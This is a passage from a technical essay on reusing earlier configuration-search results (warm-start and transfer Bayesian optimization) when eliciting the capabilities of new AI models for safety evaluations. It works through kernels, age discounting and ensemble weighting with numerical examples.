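# Reusing earlier search results when testing what a new AI model can do

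## Why evaluators search again for each new model, and what a warm start is

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do. Evaluators often run one to find out whether the model could help someone do serious harm, for instance by breaking into computer systems. Developers run these evaluations on their own models, and outside organizations run them too, including the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the research organization Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR).

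Before a language model can take such a test, somebody has to write its instructions, choose the tools it may use and decide when to stop it. A complete set of these choices is called a configuration, and the same model can score well under one configuration and badly under another. Evaluators who want to know the most a model can do therefore have to search for configurations that suit it. They have to search again for each new model, starting either from nothing or from whatever worked on earlier models. Starting from earlier results takes less work, but choices made to suit an old model may limit how well the new one does.

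### Why the best score found is only a lower bound

A configuration has five parts. The prompt is the text that tells the model what to do. The tools are programs the model can call, such as a command line or a web browser. The scaffold is the software around the model. It passes the model's actions to the tools, feeds back the results, keeps some memory of what has happened, and repeats the cycle. The sampling settings control how random the output is and how many candidate answers the model produces. The token budget is the number of tokens (roughly, word fragments) the agent may use on one attempt before the evaluator stops it.

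Elicitation is the search for configurations in which a model performs as well as it can. The techniques in AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* include prompting the model to break a task into steps, sampling several answers and keeping the best, and having copies of the model criticize one another.

Since the score depends on all of this, it belongs to the model and the configuration together. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, makes the point bluntly: a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation details only describes a test set-up. In symbols, let s(m, c) be the average score of model m under configuration c. Let C be all the possible configurations and T the few that an evaluator has tested. Then

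max of s(m, c) over T ≤ max of s(m, c) over C

simply because T is part of C. A success shows that the model can do the task. A failure may only show that nobody has yet found the right configuration. According to *The Elicitation Game*, people have drawn previously hidden capabilities out of models in numerous cases, sometimes long after release.

The inequality holds for true averages, but evaluators see only noisy measurements, so the highest of many scores tends to overstate the model's ability. Sengupta and Wang (2026) encountered this in *HARBOR* while tuning the scaffold of a coding agent at the bank JP Morgan. Five configurations that their optimizer proposed solved 17, 14, 15, 19 and 18 of 89 tasks. The configuration that solved 19 had extra features that never switched on during the run, and Sengupta and Wang attributed its score to luck.

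Safety work needs an upper bound rather than a lower one. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that gives an upper bound on how badly a model could behave in a given deployment. When the concern is human misuse, elicitation can supply that bound only if the evaluation team is at least as skilled and well staffed as the people it stands in for. That assumption may no longer hold once someone publishes a better scaffold, because attackers get it too, so Redwood Research recommends rerunning the evaluation as methods improve.

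METR (2024) took a similar view in its elicitation guidelines, acknowledging that it is hard to set an upper limit on what clever prompting and tooling might achieve. It asked evaluators to use their highest-performing version of the scaffold and then read through the failures. Some failures are spurious, such as a bug that cuts off the task instructions, and evaluators should fix those or count the run as a success. Others are real, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea. Evaluators should try to remove real failures on a separate set of practice tasks, but still count them as failures in the final test. METR described these recommendations as informed guesses that it had not yet tested.

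Even careful evaluators can run out of time, as METR did when it tested OpenAI's o1-preview. The model did not outperform the best public model METR had evaluated, but METR could not confidently say how much better it could do, because small changes to the scaffold had produced large gains and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

### What elicitation effort bought in METR's 2024 study

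In March 2024 METR published an early attempt to measure how much difference this effort makes, using agents built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The test used 195 tasks in 12 families, including small programming jobs, server repairs and estimation puzzles, and allowed 500,000 tokens per task.

The study varied the model and the scaffold separately. METR first tested three successive versions of GPT-4 with its simplest scaffold, a short prompt with Bash and Python. These were the pretrained model and two versions that OpenAI had post-trained, meaning trained further to follow instructions and behave usefully. METR then kept the newest version and improved the scaffold by adopting OpenAI's format for tool calls and adding tools for browsing, file editing and vision. In the most elaborate scaffold, the model generated eight possible actions at every step, and a second model, trained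 on 8,947 human ratings, picked one.

Post-training raised the success rate from 5% (±2) to 30% (±6), about as large a gain as METR saw from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best scaffold. METR's own scaffold work raised the rate only to 38% (±6), and that increase was not statistically significant. *Frontier Lag* cites the study as showing that elicitation matters much more than the model version, a stronger claim than these numbers support. METR did find that a poor scaffold can easily reduce performance. With the same model, two open-source scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold.

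METR acknowledged that its staff had spent only a day or two on prompting the raw model, that the tasks did not focus on dangerous capabilities, and that it could fine-tune only through OpenAI's public interface. It also noted that it had reused techniques, developing most of them on GPT-4 and applying them to GPT-3.5 Turbo largely unchanged. The weaker model might have done better with techniques developed for it, in which case the study overstated the gap between the two models.

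*Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) reports that six open-weight models all achieved real success on agent tasks without post-training. This suggests that METR's 5% for raw GPT-4 was partly due to weak elicitation, as METR suspected, though newer pretrained models may also be better. Among the six models, strong ones tended to stay strong across scaffolds, but the exact ranking changed.

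Scaffold work again brought little gain in at least one later case. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a forum post of April 2026, reports that METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, and found no significant difference. METR's *february 2026 progress report* (2026) also mentions published research on how scaffolds affect its "time horizon", a measure of the length of task a model can complete.

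### Why nobody tests every configuration

Even a modest set of options, such as 6 prompts, 4 scaffolds, 5 sets of tools and 4 token budgets, gives an evaluator 6 × 4 × 5 × 4 = 480 configurations without changing the sampling settings. A fifth scaffold would add another 120.

One run through Sengupta and Wang's 89 tasks took about two hours, and their daily token allowance limited them to between five and ten full runs a week. Testing 480 configurations would therefore take 48 to 96 weeks, by which time the developer would probably have released another model. They were also using a small, cheap model. Under METR's 2024 rules, one attempt at each of 195 tasks could use up to 97.5 million tokens, so 480 configurations could use nearly 47 billion. Because results are noisy, a single run of each configuration would still leave much uncertain. Real agents also have more settings to choose from.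 Sengupta and Wang's had about 40, mostly on/off switches, and 40 such switches allow more than a trillion combinations.

So evaluators test a small sample, and what they learn depends on how they choose it.

### Bayesian optimization

Bayesian optimization is a method for choosing the sample when every test is expensive. Its main use in machine learning has been to tune hyperparameters, the settings of a learning algorithm that a person must fix before training begins. Bai, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transfer Learning for Bayesian Optimization*, set out the loop roughly as follows:

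1. Test a few starting configurations.
2. Fit a surrogate model to the results so far. The surrogate predicts the score of every untested configuration and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction.
3. Use an acquisition function, a rule that turns those predictions into a choice, to pick the next configuration.
4. Test it, add the result to the data and go back to step 2.

When the budget runs out, the evaluator keeps the configuration with the best observed score.

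The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts similar scores for similar configurations. It has a mean function, which gives the score to expect from a configuration before any testing, and a kernel, which sets how strongly the scores of two configurations are correlated. Together they form the prior, the assumptions the search starts with. Each test then moves the predictions for similar configurations towards the observed result and reduces their uncertainty, while predictions for unrelated configurations hardly change.

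For a numerical setting such as a token budget, similarity can mean closeness in value. Prompts and tool sets have no natural distance, so someone has to define one. Sengupta and Wang coded each switch as +1 or −1, so two configurations are similar when most of their switches agree.

The acquisition function has to balance two aims: testing near the best result so far, and testing where little is known. One standard choice is the upper confidence bound:

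UCB(c) = μ(c) + κσ(c)

Here μ(c) is the predicted mean score of configuration c, σ(c) is the standard deviation of that prediction, and κ (kappa) is a number that the evaluator picks. The evaluator next tests the configuration for which the formula gives the highest value. Raising κ shifts the choice from configurations with high predicted scores towards those with uncertain predictions. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Recent Advances in Bayesian Optimization*, write the same formula with β in place of κ.

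For example, suppose the prior gives every configuration a mean of 40% and a standard deviation of 10 points. The evaluator tests configuration A and measures 52%. Configuration B has the same scaffold as A and a slightly different prompt, and under the kernel their scores have a correlation of 0.8. Configuration C has nothing in common with A, so its correlation with A is 0. Ignoring measurement noise, the predicted mean for B rises to 40 + 0.8 × (52 − 40) = 49.6%, and its standard deviation falls to 10 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 6 points. The prediction for C doesn't change. If κ is 1, the mean plus κ standard deviations is 55.6 for B and 50 for C, so the evaluator tests B next. If κ is 3, the totals are 67.6 and 70, so the evaluator tests C instead.

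The 40%, the 10 points and the 0.8 were all assumptions. When there are only one or two results, these assumptions determine nearly everything the search does, and evaluators need some basis for choosing them.

### Cold starts and warm starts

A cold start is a search that uses nothing from searches on earlier models. Bai and colleagues explain that this kind of search is weak early on, because a surrogate with few observations is inaccurate and guides the search badly, and that many users cannot run enough trials to get past this phase.

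A warm start begins from results, configurations or assumptions that come from earlier models. The earlier model is the source model and the new one is the target model. The case for warm starts rests on an empirical regularity: similar problems tend to have similar good and bad regions, even when the best point moves. Several things can cross from source to target:

- Measurements. The scores of configurations on the source model can enter the surrogate for the target model, with some allowance for how alike the two models are.
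- A learned prior. If records of many earlier searches exist, an algorithm can fit the mean function and kernel to them, or learn the acquisition function itself.
- Starting points. The first configurations that the evaluator tests on the target model can be ones that did well before.
- A narrowed space. The evaluator can drop options that did badly on every source model and search only the rest.
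- Prompts and scaffolds. The evaluator can keep the actual text and software, either as a base for further changes or exactly as they are. Using them unchanged is zero-shot transfer.

Evaluators can easily reuse old prompts and scaffolds without noticing, because doing so requires no statistics. An evaluator might run a proper cold start over the 480 configurations above and still rely heavily on earlier work, because the 6 prompts and 4 scaffolds were written with earlier models in mind. The search can't find a scaffold outside those 4, whatever the value of κ.

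*MemoHarness* (2026), a method for optimizing scaffolds automatically, deliberately avoids a warm start. Its search begins with no worked examples, tools or memory, so that the final scaffold includes only components supported by evidence from the search. The drawback is that the search must rediscover whatever earlier developers already knew.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on how well old choices carry over, and the evidence is mixed. AISI describes current elicitation methods as "poorly transferable across models and tasks". In *SelfSearch* (2026), agents developed by an automated search with one model beat the initial agent by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points when run with a different model. In one comparison in *Belief-Calibrated Optimization* (2026), a scaffold optimized on one model had a pass rate 0.111 lower on a new model than the scaffold the search had started from. Negative transfer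 is when a warm start does worse than a cold start would have done with the same budget. Neither comparison measures this directly, since neither included a fresh search on the new model with the same budget.

### Whether capability evaluations use formal transfer

Searches in December 2026 found no published capability evaluation that used formal transfer optimization to reuse a configuration search from one model release on the next. The searches did not cover system cards, the reports that developers publish alongside new models, so those could contain an exception.

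Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, used Bayesian optimization to find inputs that make a model fail, with limited access to the model. Sengupta and Wang applied it to configurations and used a warm start, but the earlier results came from four rounds of hand-tuning on the same model. Their search used the equivalent of about 3.5 full runs and returned a configuration that solved 17 of 89 tasks. That equalled the best hand-tuned configuration and beat the plain scaffold by two tasks, a difference well within the noise. They state that a new model requires a new run of the optimizer. They expect earlier runs on related models to sharpen its prior, but they did not test this.

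*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is the closest related method that carries results from one model to another. It builds a Gaussian process prior from other models' results on a benchmark and uses it to estimate how often a new model fails. The method selects which questions to ask, so it needs fewer of them for each score, but it doesn't search for a better prompt or scaffold. With 1% of the questions from each of nine datasets, and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the new model, the best-performing type of prior gave failure rates that were off by 0.3 to 4.8 percentage points, compared with 4.0 to 10.8 for random samples of the same size.

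However, this was a re-enactment, and the pool of source models included later releases such as Gemini 3 Pro. An evaluator testing a new release has only older models to draw on. Huang and colleagues found that a careless choice of source models could raise the error by up to 100 times.

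## Carrying measurements from an old model into a statistical model of the new one

The results of an earlier search form a table in which each row gives a model, a configuration and a score. The crudest way to reuse the table is to treat the old rows as if they came from the new model. The surrogate would then start with low uncertainty about configurations that nobody has tried on the new model, and its predictions would be wrong wherever the two models differ. Several better methods keep the old rows but give them less influence, and they differ mainly in how they calculate the reduction.

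Researchers developed these methods mostly to tune machine-learning algorithms, but also to manage inventory and choose among sensors. None of their experiments involved prompts or scaffolds.

### One surrogate for both models

Swersky, Snoek and Adams (2013), in *Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization*, fitted a single Gaussian process to old and new results together. Their "tasks" were mostly datasets on which they tuned the same learning algorithm, but a task could equally be a language model under evaluation. The kernel then has to cover pairs of models as well as pairs of configurations, and they built it by multiplication:

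K((m, c), (m′, c′)) = K_model(m, m′) × K_config(c, c′)

The first factor sets how similar two models are, and the second is the ordinary kernel for configurations. Suppose the source and target models have a correlation of 0.9, and two configurations have a correlation of 0.8. The source model's score under one configuration then has a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 with the target model's score under the other. The evaluator can therefore learn something about similar configurations on the new model from an old test, though less than from a new one.

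The predictions follow from the standard Gaussian process formulas, which Wang and colleagues write as

μ(c) = kᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹y

σ²(c) = k₀ − kᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹k

Here y is the list of all scores so far, from either model, with the prior mean subtracted. K holds the covariances between those scores, and k holds the covariance of each one with the score the evaluator wants to predict. The prior variance of that score is k₀, σₙ² is the variance of the measurement noise, and I is the identity matrix.

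Swersky and colleagues reused completed searches on new problems. They went from small photographs to street-view house numbers, for example, and from one collection of handwritten digits to a larger one. In all four comparisons, the warm start found better settings much sooner than a cold start. Copying the best old settings unchanged worked well in some cases and badly in others. They found that the best settings for one task were usually not optimal for the next.

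The measured time savings came from a different setup, where the search could still run new tests on a related task that was faster to run. It found the best settings for a digit classifier in 40 minutes instead of 100. For a model of topics in 200,000 documents, it took about 6 days instead of 10, partly by testing settings on 50,000 documents first. An evaluator could do something similar if the old model is still available and costs less to run.

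### How a high correlation can block a good configuration

Suppose an evaluator puts scores in standard units, so that 0 is an average configuration and 1 is one standard deviation better. The prior variance is 1 and the noise variance is 0.25. One configuration scored −1.5 on the source model, and nobody has tried it on the target model. With a single old result y and a correlation of ρ (rho) between the models, the formulas reduce to

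mean = ρy / (1 + 0.25)

variance = 1 − ρ² / (1 + 0.25)

If ρ is 0.9, the target model's predicted score has a mean of −1.08 and a variance of 0.352. If ρ is 0.3, the mean is −0.36 and the variance is 0.928, which is not much different from having no data.

If the evaluator chooses tests by the upper confidence bound with κ = 2, a correlation of 0.9 gives this configuration a bound of −1.08 + 2 × √0.352, or about 0.11. A configuration with no data from either model gets 0 + 2 × 1 = 2.0, so the evaluator tests that one instead. When the correlation is right, a warm start saves money this way. A configuration that scored +1.5 on the source model would get 2.27 and be tested first.

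When the correlation is wrong, the blocked configuration can wait a very long time to be tested. Suppose an unrelated configuration's results on the target model keep averaging exactly 0. After n tests, its upper confidence bound is 2/√(1 + 4n), which takes 88 tests to fall below 0.11. If the search has found a configuration that really scores 0.2, that configuration's bound will settle near 0.2, and the blocked configuration may never be tested.

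In theory the evaluator can fix this by raising κ as tests accumulate, but the usual schedules raise it very slowly. In their simulations for *Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, Bogunovic, Scarlett and Cevher (2016) used a schedule that would take κ from 2.2 after 100 tests to 3.5 after about a million. An evaluator who already had a configuration known to score 1 would not test the blocked configuration until κ reached 3.5.

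Suppose somebody runs the test and the result is +2. The prediction moves 58% of the way from −1.08 to 2, which brings the mean to about 0.72. The result is also strong evidence about the correlation, because scores of −1.5 and +2 are nearly 180 times as likely to occur together if ρ is 0.3 as if it is 0.9. With ρ at 0.3, the new mean would be about 1.5. The harm therefore comes from never running the test, since a single result would correct most of the error.

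### Why nobody knows the correlation before testing

The correlation ρ between two models describes pairs of scores, one from each model under the same or similar configurations, and no pairs exist before the target model's first test. The old results are equally probable under every value of ρ, so no number of them can change the evaluator's beliefs about ρ. Swersky and colleagues acknowledge that the old tasks become useful only once the new task has enough observations to estimate the relationship properly. Until then, the evaluator has to rely on a prior for ρ, including during the first few tests, when a warm start should help most.

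Estimating the correlation between two models' results can require testing many configurations on both. If ten such configurations show a correlation of 0.6, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true correlation runs from about −0.05 to 0.89. At the pace of Sengupta and Wang's tests, collecting those ten pairs of results would have taken one to two weeks.

An evaluator could instead measure how well each earlier model's scores predicted its successor's. This gives a reasonable first guess, and priors learned from many earlier searches use the same idea. But it assumes that the new release will differ from its predecessor about as much as previous releases did, which is doubtful when the release adds a new capability.

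The configurations tested on both models are also a skewed sample, because the acquisition function mostly picks ones that did well on the source model. Most of the evidence about ρ therefore comes from the top of the old ranking, and the two models may agree there but disagree at the bottom. If the statistical model uses one value of ρ for every configuration, agreement at the top keeps the correlation high for all of them, including those nobody has retested.

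### Modelling the difference between two models

Poloczek, Wang and Frazier (2016), in *Warm Starting Bayesian Optimization*, also used one Gaussian process for everything, but they modelled how far each old problem differs from the new one. Write s(0, c) for the target model's score under configuration c, and s(m, c) for the score of source model m. Then

s(m, c) = s(0, c) + δₘ(c)

The difference δₘ is an unknown function of the configuration. It has its own Gaussian process prior with a mean of zero, independent of the target model's scores and of the differences for other source models. The covariance between any two results is therefore K₀(c, c′), plus Kₘ(c, c′) if both came from the same source model m.

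The variance of δ now determines the correlation between the two models, which ρ specified directly before. If the target model's scores have a variance of 1, a difference with a variance of 0.23 gives a correlation of 0.9, and a difference with a variance of about 10 gives a correlation of 0.3. Someone still has to choose this variance or estimate it from data, so the method still has the problem of the unknown correlation.

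The kernel from Poloczek and colleagues lets the surrogate learn that two models differ in one part of the space and agree in another. Suppose the target model does much better than the source model whenever it has a web browser. A few tests with the browser will raise the predictions for other configurations that include it, with less effect on configurations without one. Poloczek and colleagues criticized the earlier multi-task kernel for applying one correlation across the whole space and for requiring that correlation to be positive. Their own kernel doesn't really remove the second restriction, because the covariance between two models' scores under the same configuration is K₀(c, c), which is a variance and cannot be negative.

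The method assumes that each source model's difference from the target is independent of the others. This could be a bigger problem for evaluators, because successive models from one developer may share weaknesses. In the example above, one source model with a score of −1.5 leaves the configuration with an upper confidence bound of about 0.1. A second source model with the same score lowers the bound to about −0.3, even if both failed for the same reason. Poloczek and colleagues sketched a variant in which every task, including the new one, is modeled as a deviation from an unobserved ideal task. Under that variant, some uncertainty about the new model would remain even if all the old results agreed.

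For their experiments they chose tests with an acquisition function called the knowledge gradient. It picks the test that they expect to raise the best predicted score the most:

KG(c) = E[highest predicted mean after testing c] − highest predicted mean now

Poloczek and colleagues compared their warm start with the same acquisition function started cold, and with EGO, an older cold-start algorithm. One set of problems used versions of the Rosenbrock function, a standard two-dimensional test problem. Given the results of one 25-step search on a related version, the warm start found a near-optimal solution after one or two tests. However, some of these versions hardly differed. Two added terms no larger than 0.03 to a function that was measured with a noise standard deviation of 0.5.

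The other experiment, which was closer to a real problem, used a simulator of a factory that assembles five products from eight items. The search had to choose a target stock level for each item. The warm start had data from two earlier 50-step searches and reached about 95% of the best possible result after ten tests. Without old data, the knowledge gradient was about 25% short of the best result after ten tests and about 15% short after 20. It needed 50 tests to come within about 4%, and EGO had reached only 50% to 60% of the optimum by then. These figures are averages over at least 100 repetitions. If anything, the comparison favoured the cold starts, because Poloczek and colleagues tuned the kernel settings of those methods separately for each problem.

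So the warm start needed about a fifth of the tests. But the factory problems differed by only a few percent. For example, demand for two products fell by 3–5%, or holding costs rose by 5%. A new language model can differ from the last one by far more, and the experiment provides little evidence of how a warm start would perform in that case.

### Weakening old results with age

Evaluators often have results from several generations of models, and it seems natural to trust the recent ones more. Bogunovic and colleagues built this into the prior. They assumed that the function under study drifts a little at every time step:

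sₜ₊₁(c) = √(1 − ε) × sₜ(c) + √ε × gₜ₊₁(c)

Each g is a fresh random function from the same Gaussian process, and ε (epsilon) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the rate of change. If ε is 0, nothing ever changes. If it is 1, each step is unrelated to the one before. The two square roots keep the overall variance constant. It follows that a result from a steps ago has its covariance with the present multiplied by

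(1 − ε)^(a/2)

This is another form of the ρ in the earlier example. If each step is one model release, an ε of 0.19 gives a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring releases. The table shows what then happens to a configuration that scored −1.5, depending on how long ago it got that score.

| Releases since the score of −1.5 | Correlation | Predicted mean | Variance | Upper confidence bound (κ = 2) |
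|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | −1.08 | 0.352 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.81 | −0.97 | 0.475 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.73 | −0.87 | 0.575 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 0.53 | −0.64 | 0.774 | 1.12 |

An old failure gradually stops counting against a configuration, even if nobody tests that configuration again. Six releases later, the configuration still ranks behind one with no data, which scores 2.0, but it is much closer to being tested again.

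Bogunovic and colleagues compared this gradual forgetting with two alternatives. One never forgets, and the other discards all its data at regular intervals, like an evaluator who makes a cold start at every release. In simulations, gradual forgetting beat regular resets at every rate of change they tried, because the search did badly just after each reset.

They also checked what happens when the assumed rate of change, ε, is wrong. When the true value was 0.01, results worsened only slowly as the assumed rate rose above it. A slight underestimate did no harm, but beyond a certain point the losses grew quickly, and assuming no change at all gave the worst result in the range. This suggests that an evaluator who is unsure how much a new model differs from the last would do better to assume too much change than too little, although the simulated functions did drift in the way the method assumes.

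On real data, they estimated ε by maximum likelihood, choosing the value that makes past observations most probable. One test used 46 temperature sensors at an Intel laboratory, and the task was to pick the hottest sensor every ten minutes. Three days of readings gave an ε of 0.03, so a reading lost half its influence in about seven and a half hours. Over the next two days, the version without forgetting did well for a short time but ended up barely better than choosing at random. On motorway traffic data, where each test lasted only 84 steps, gradual forgetting performed best on most days and roughly tied on the others.

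Sensor readings change continually, while a fixed release of a language model stays the same until another replaces it. Bogunovic and colleagues say their model mainly suits steady change and suggest that methods for detecting sudden changes could improve it. The evaluator also has to decide what counts as a step. The formula can handle irregular intervals between releases if a is a number of months. *Time-varying Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization with Non-constant Evaluation Time* (2020) extends the theory to tests that take unequal lengths of time. But months may be a poor measure of change, because a minor update can arrive half a year after the last release and a very different model can follow a few weeks later.

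### Weighting each old search by how well it ranks

The age discount weakens all results from the same date equally, whether or not they help. Feurer, Letham and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Transfer Learning for Bayesian Optimization*, judge each old search by how well it predicts the new results. They fit a separate surrogate to every old search, fit another to the target's results, and combine the predictions:

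predicted score of c = Σ wᵢ μᵢ(c)

Here μᵢ(c) is the prediction of surrogate i, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. To set the weights, they count how many pairs of tested configurations each surrogate puts in the wrong order:

Lᵢ = Σₖ Σₗ 1[(μᵢ(cₖ) < μᵢ(cₗ)) ≠ (yₖ < yₗ)]

The term inside the sums is 1 if the surrogate ranks configurations k and l differently from the measured scores y, and 0 otherwise. Suppose an evaluator has tested four configurations on the target model, which scored 30%, 35%, 50% and 20%. One source model's surrogate predicts 25%, 28%, 33% and 15%. Every prediction is too low, but the order is right, so no pairs are misranked. Another source model's surrogate predicts 40%, 30%, 20% and 35%. Its average is closer to the target model's, but it misranks five of the six pairs.

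Comparing only the order of scores suits a search, which needs to find the best configuration rather than predict its exact score. It also suits new releases, which often score higher than their predecessors on all configurations. A joint Gaussian process needs all the scores on a common scale, and the evaluator can't work out the new model's average and spread without some results from it. Bai and colleagues list differences in scale and noise among the main difficulties of transfer.

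The full procedure has five steps:

1. Fit one surrogate to each old search and store it.
2. Refit the target's own surrogate after every new test.
3. Draw a random sample of the target's results with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all, and count each surrogate's misranked pairs on it. Do this many times.
4. Give each surrogate a weight equal to the share of samples in which it had the fewest misranked pairs, splitting ties equally.
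5. Use the weighted predictions to choose the next test.

The target's surrogate is fitted to the same results used to judge it, so Feurer and colleagues leave out one result at a time and test how well the surrogate ranks it among the others. This needs at least three results, so before then every surrogate gets the same weight. Early on, the target's surrogate has too little data to rank results well, and most of the weight goes to the old surrogates. As results come in, its rankings improve and it gets most of the weight.

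With dozens of old searches, a few bad ones will look best in some samples by luck, and their small weights add up. The original 2018 version of the method dropped an old surrogate if its median number of misranked pairs was above the 95th percentile for the target's own surrogate. Feurer and colleagues' later software makes the decision partly random:

probability of dropping surrogate i = 1 − (1 − t/T) × bᵢ

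Here t is the number of tests so far, T is the budget, and bᵢ is the share of samples in which old surrogate i made fewer mistakes than the target's surrogate. If an old surrogate makes fewer mistakes in 80% of samples, the chance of dropping it is 1 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 40% a quarter of the way through the budget and 80% three quarters of the way through. By the end, the chance is 100% for every old surrogate, so even useful old data is dropped.

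The 2018 version reported two sets of experiments with real data. The first tuned a classifier called a support vector machine on 50 datasets, with 288 possible settings for each. Each dataset was the target in turn, and the other 49 were sources with 50 results each. From the fifth test onwards, the ranking method did better on average than a cold start and two versions of an older transfer method. More than half of the 49 sources had no weight from the start, and only about ten still had any after 20 tests. Evaluators who keep results from many models should perhaps expect most of those results to be of little use for any one new model.

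The older method also weights sources by their misranked pairs, but the user has to set the threshold for dropping a source. When the researchers set a very lenient threshold of 90% of pairs, the method had the fastest start of all and led after five tests. By the 15th test it had fallen behind the cold start, a clear case of negative transfer.

The second set of experiments used Facebook's system for training image classifiers. The researchers tuned three settings for each of eight classifiers, drawing on 270 results from nine earlier searches. The warm start did better after nine tests than the cold start did after 20. The reduction mattered because tuning the classifier with the largest dataset from cold took around 2,500 hours of processor time. By the 20th test, the target's surrogate held about half the weight.

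The 2022 version had a much larger evaluation, with 249 tuning tasks and nine rival methods. Feurer and colleagues reported that it improved on the best existing methods without adjustment for particular benchmarks. They also proved that even if all the old data mislead, the method slows the search by no more than a fixed factor compared with starting without that data.

### Guarding against misleading old data

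Trinkle, Ha and Chan (2026) ran the most recent comparison of these ensembles in *An Empirical Study on Ensemble-Based Transfer Learning Bayesian Optimisation*. They tried seven ways of weighting old surrogates on nine benchmarks, with 100 tests per search. Most of the benchmarks involved tuning machine-learning algorithms, and several mixed numerical settings with categories, as a search over prompts, tools and token budgets would.

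No method was best on every benchmark, but banning negative weights helped fairly consistently. A negative weight would amount to preferring whatever did worst on an old task, and Trinkle and colleagues argue that a related task is unlikely to be useful with its ranking reversed. If a new model does reverse an old ranking, however, the ban means the surrogate can only ignore the old results, not learn from the reversal. On eight of the nine benchmarks, the best method started from configurations chosen using the old data rather than from random ones.

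Four of the seven weighting methods used regression with a penalty on large weights to find the mix of old predictions that best fit the new results. With only a few new results, the standard way of choosing the penalty set it so high that every old surrogate got a weight of zero. Trinkle and colleagues solved this by treating each old task in turn as the new one, finding the best penalty for it, and taking the median. An evaluator might guess ρ from past transitions in the same way.

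Six of the seven methods take only the predicted mean from the old surrogates and get the uncertainty from the target's surrogate alone. For the blocked configuration, the source surrogate predicts −1.2, but the standard deviation stays at 1 because nobody has tried that configuration on the target model. Even with all the weight on the old surrogate, the configuration's upper confidence bound is −1.2 + 2 = 0.8 instead of 0.11. An average configuration's bound falls below 0.8 after two tests, whereas it took 88 to fall below 0.11. The drawback is that the search uses more tests to confirm failures that do carry over.

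Trinkle and colleagues also tried switching automatically between the full ensemble and an ordinary cold-start surrogate. Their rule compares the prediction errors after each of the last two tests. If the error has risen, the chance of switching is the latest error minus the average of the two, divided by that average. A rise from 0.4 to 0.6 gives a chance of (0.6 − 0.5)/0.5 = 20%. If the latest test produced the best score so far, the chance is zero. The results varied by benchmark, and the researchers concluded that this part of the method needs more work.

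The exception for a new best score looks risky for an evaluator, because a search can keep making small improvements to an old favourite, and the rule won't switch away from the old data while it does. The ranking weights have a similar gap. An old surrogate loses weight only when it misranks configurations tested on the new model, and its own predictions help determine which ones are tested. If it ranks the top five correctly and the evaluator tests only those, it loses no weight, even if the configuration it ranks last would now be the best. Only tests chosen without the old data can reveal that, which is a reason to reserve part of the budget for them.

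## Learning a prior or a search rule from many earlier searches

Meta-learning treats the old searches as a sample from a large family of similar tasks, instead of carrying over scores from particular old models. It learns what these tasks have in common and assumes that the new task belongs to the same family.

Suppose an evaluator has tested three configurations on four earlier models, with these scores in percent:

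| Configuration | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 35 |
| B | 24 | 36 | 44 | 56 | 40 |
| C | 35 | 25 | 25 | 35 | 30 |

The evaluator can compute a prior from this table. The prior mean for each configuration is its average score. The covariance between two configurations is the average product of their deviations from those means. It is 130 for A and B (a correlation of 0.997) and 0 for A and C. If a fifth model scores 60% under A, the predicted score under B rises from 40% to 40 + (130/125) × (60 − 35) = 66%, ignoring noise. The prediction for C stays at 30%.

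The calculation no longer needs ρ, the unknown correlation between old and new models, so nobody has to specify how closely the fifth model resembles any of the other four. It instead assumes that the fifth model comes from the same family as the others.

### Pre-training a Gaussian process on past tasks

Wang, Dahl and colleagues (2021), in *Pre-trained Gaussian processes for Bayesian optimization*, extended this idea to incomplete tables and to settings that vary continuously. Their method, HyperBO, takes in the scores from each past task. It trains a mean function, a kernel and a noise level, using a small neural network for the first two, and produces a Gaussian process prior for the new search. Training looks for the prior that maximizes

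(1/N) Σᵢ log p(scores on task i | mean function, kernel, noise)

where N is the number of past tasks. If all the past tasks have results for the same configurations, HyperBO can instead compute averages and covariances as in the table above and fit the Gaussian process to those. After that the prior stays fixed, and new results only update the predictions. The computing cost grows in proportion to the number of past tasks, whereas for the joint Gaussian process of Swersky and colleagues it grows with the cube.

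To test HyperBO, the team trained neural networks with about 50,000 combinations of settings, which took roughly 12,000 machine-days. The results, called PD1, cover 24 tasks, each a combination of a dataset, a network and a batch size. In each task, the search chose four settings that control the learning rate and momentum. For each test task, the team removed every past task that used the same dataset, which left at most 18 to learn from. On most tasks, HyperBO needed no more than a third as many tests as the best competing method, and a seventh as many as random search. On HPO-B, a collection of 16 tuning problems for older kinds of machine-learning model, it was at least ten times as fast as the best competitor.

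These savings depended on having plenty of old data. With only four results per past task, every learned method did worse than a cold start with an expert's hand-tuned prior. The version of HyperBO that uses matching configurations beat that cold start by a wide margin at about 100 results per task, and the other version needed about 200. When the team varied the number of past tasks, both versions beat the hand-tuned cold start once they had 18 or more. Testing 100 configurations on each of 18 old models would take an evaluator 1,800 full runs, or about three and a half years at Sengupta and Wang's fastest pace.

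Wang and colleagues also proved guarantees, on the condition that the past tasks and the new one are all independent draws from the same Gaussian process. One theorem says that the search will probably return a configuration close to the best one, with a remaining gap that depends on the measurement noise. It requires

N > T + 4 log(12/δ)

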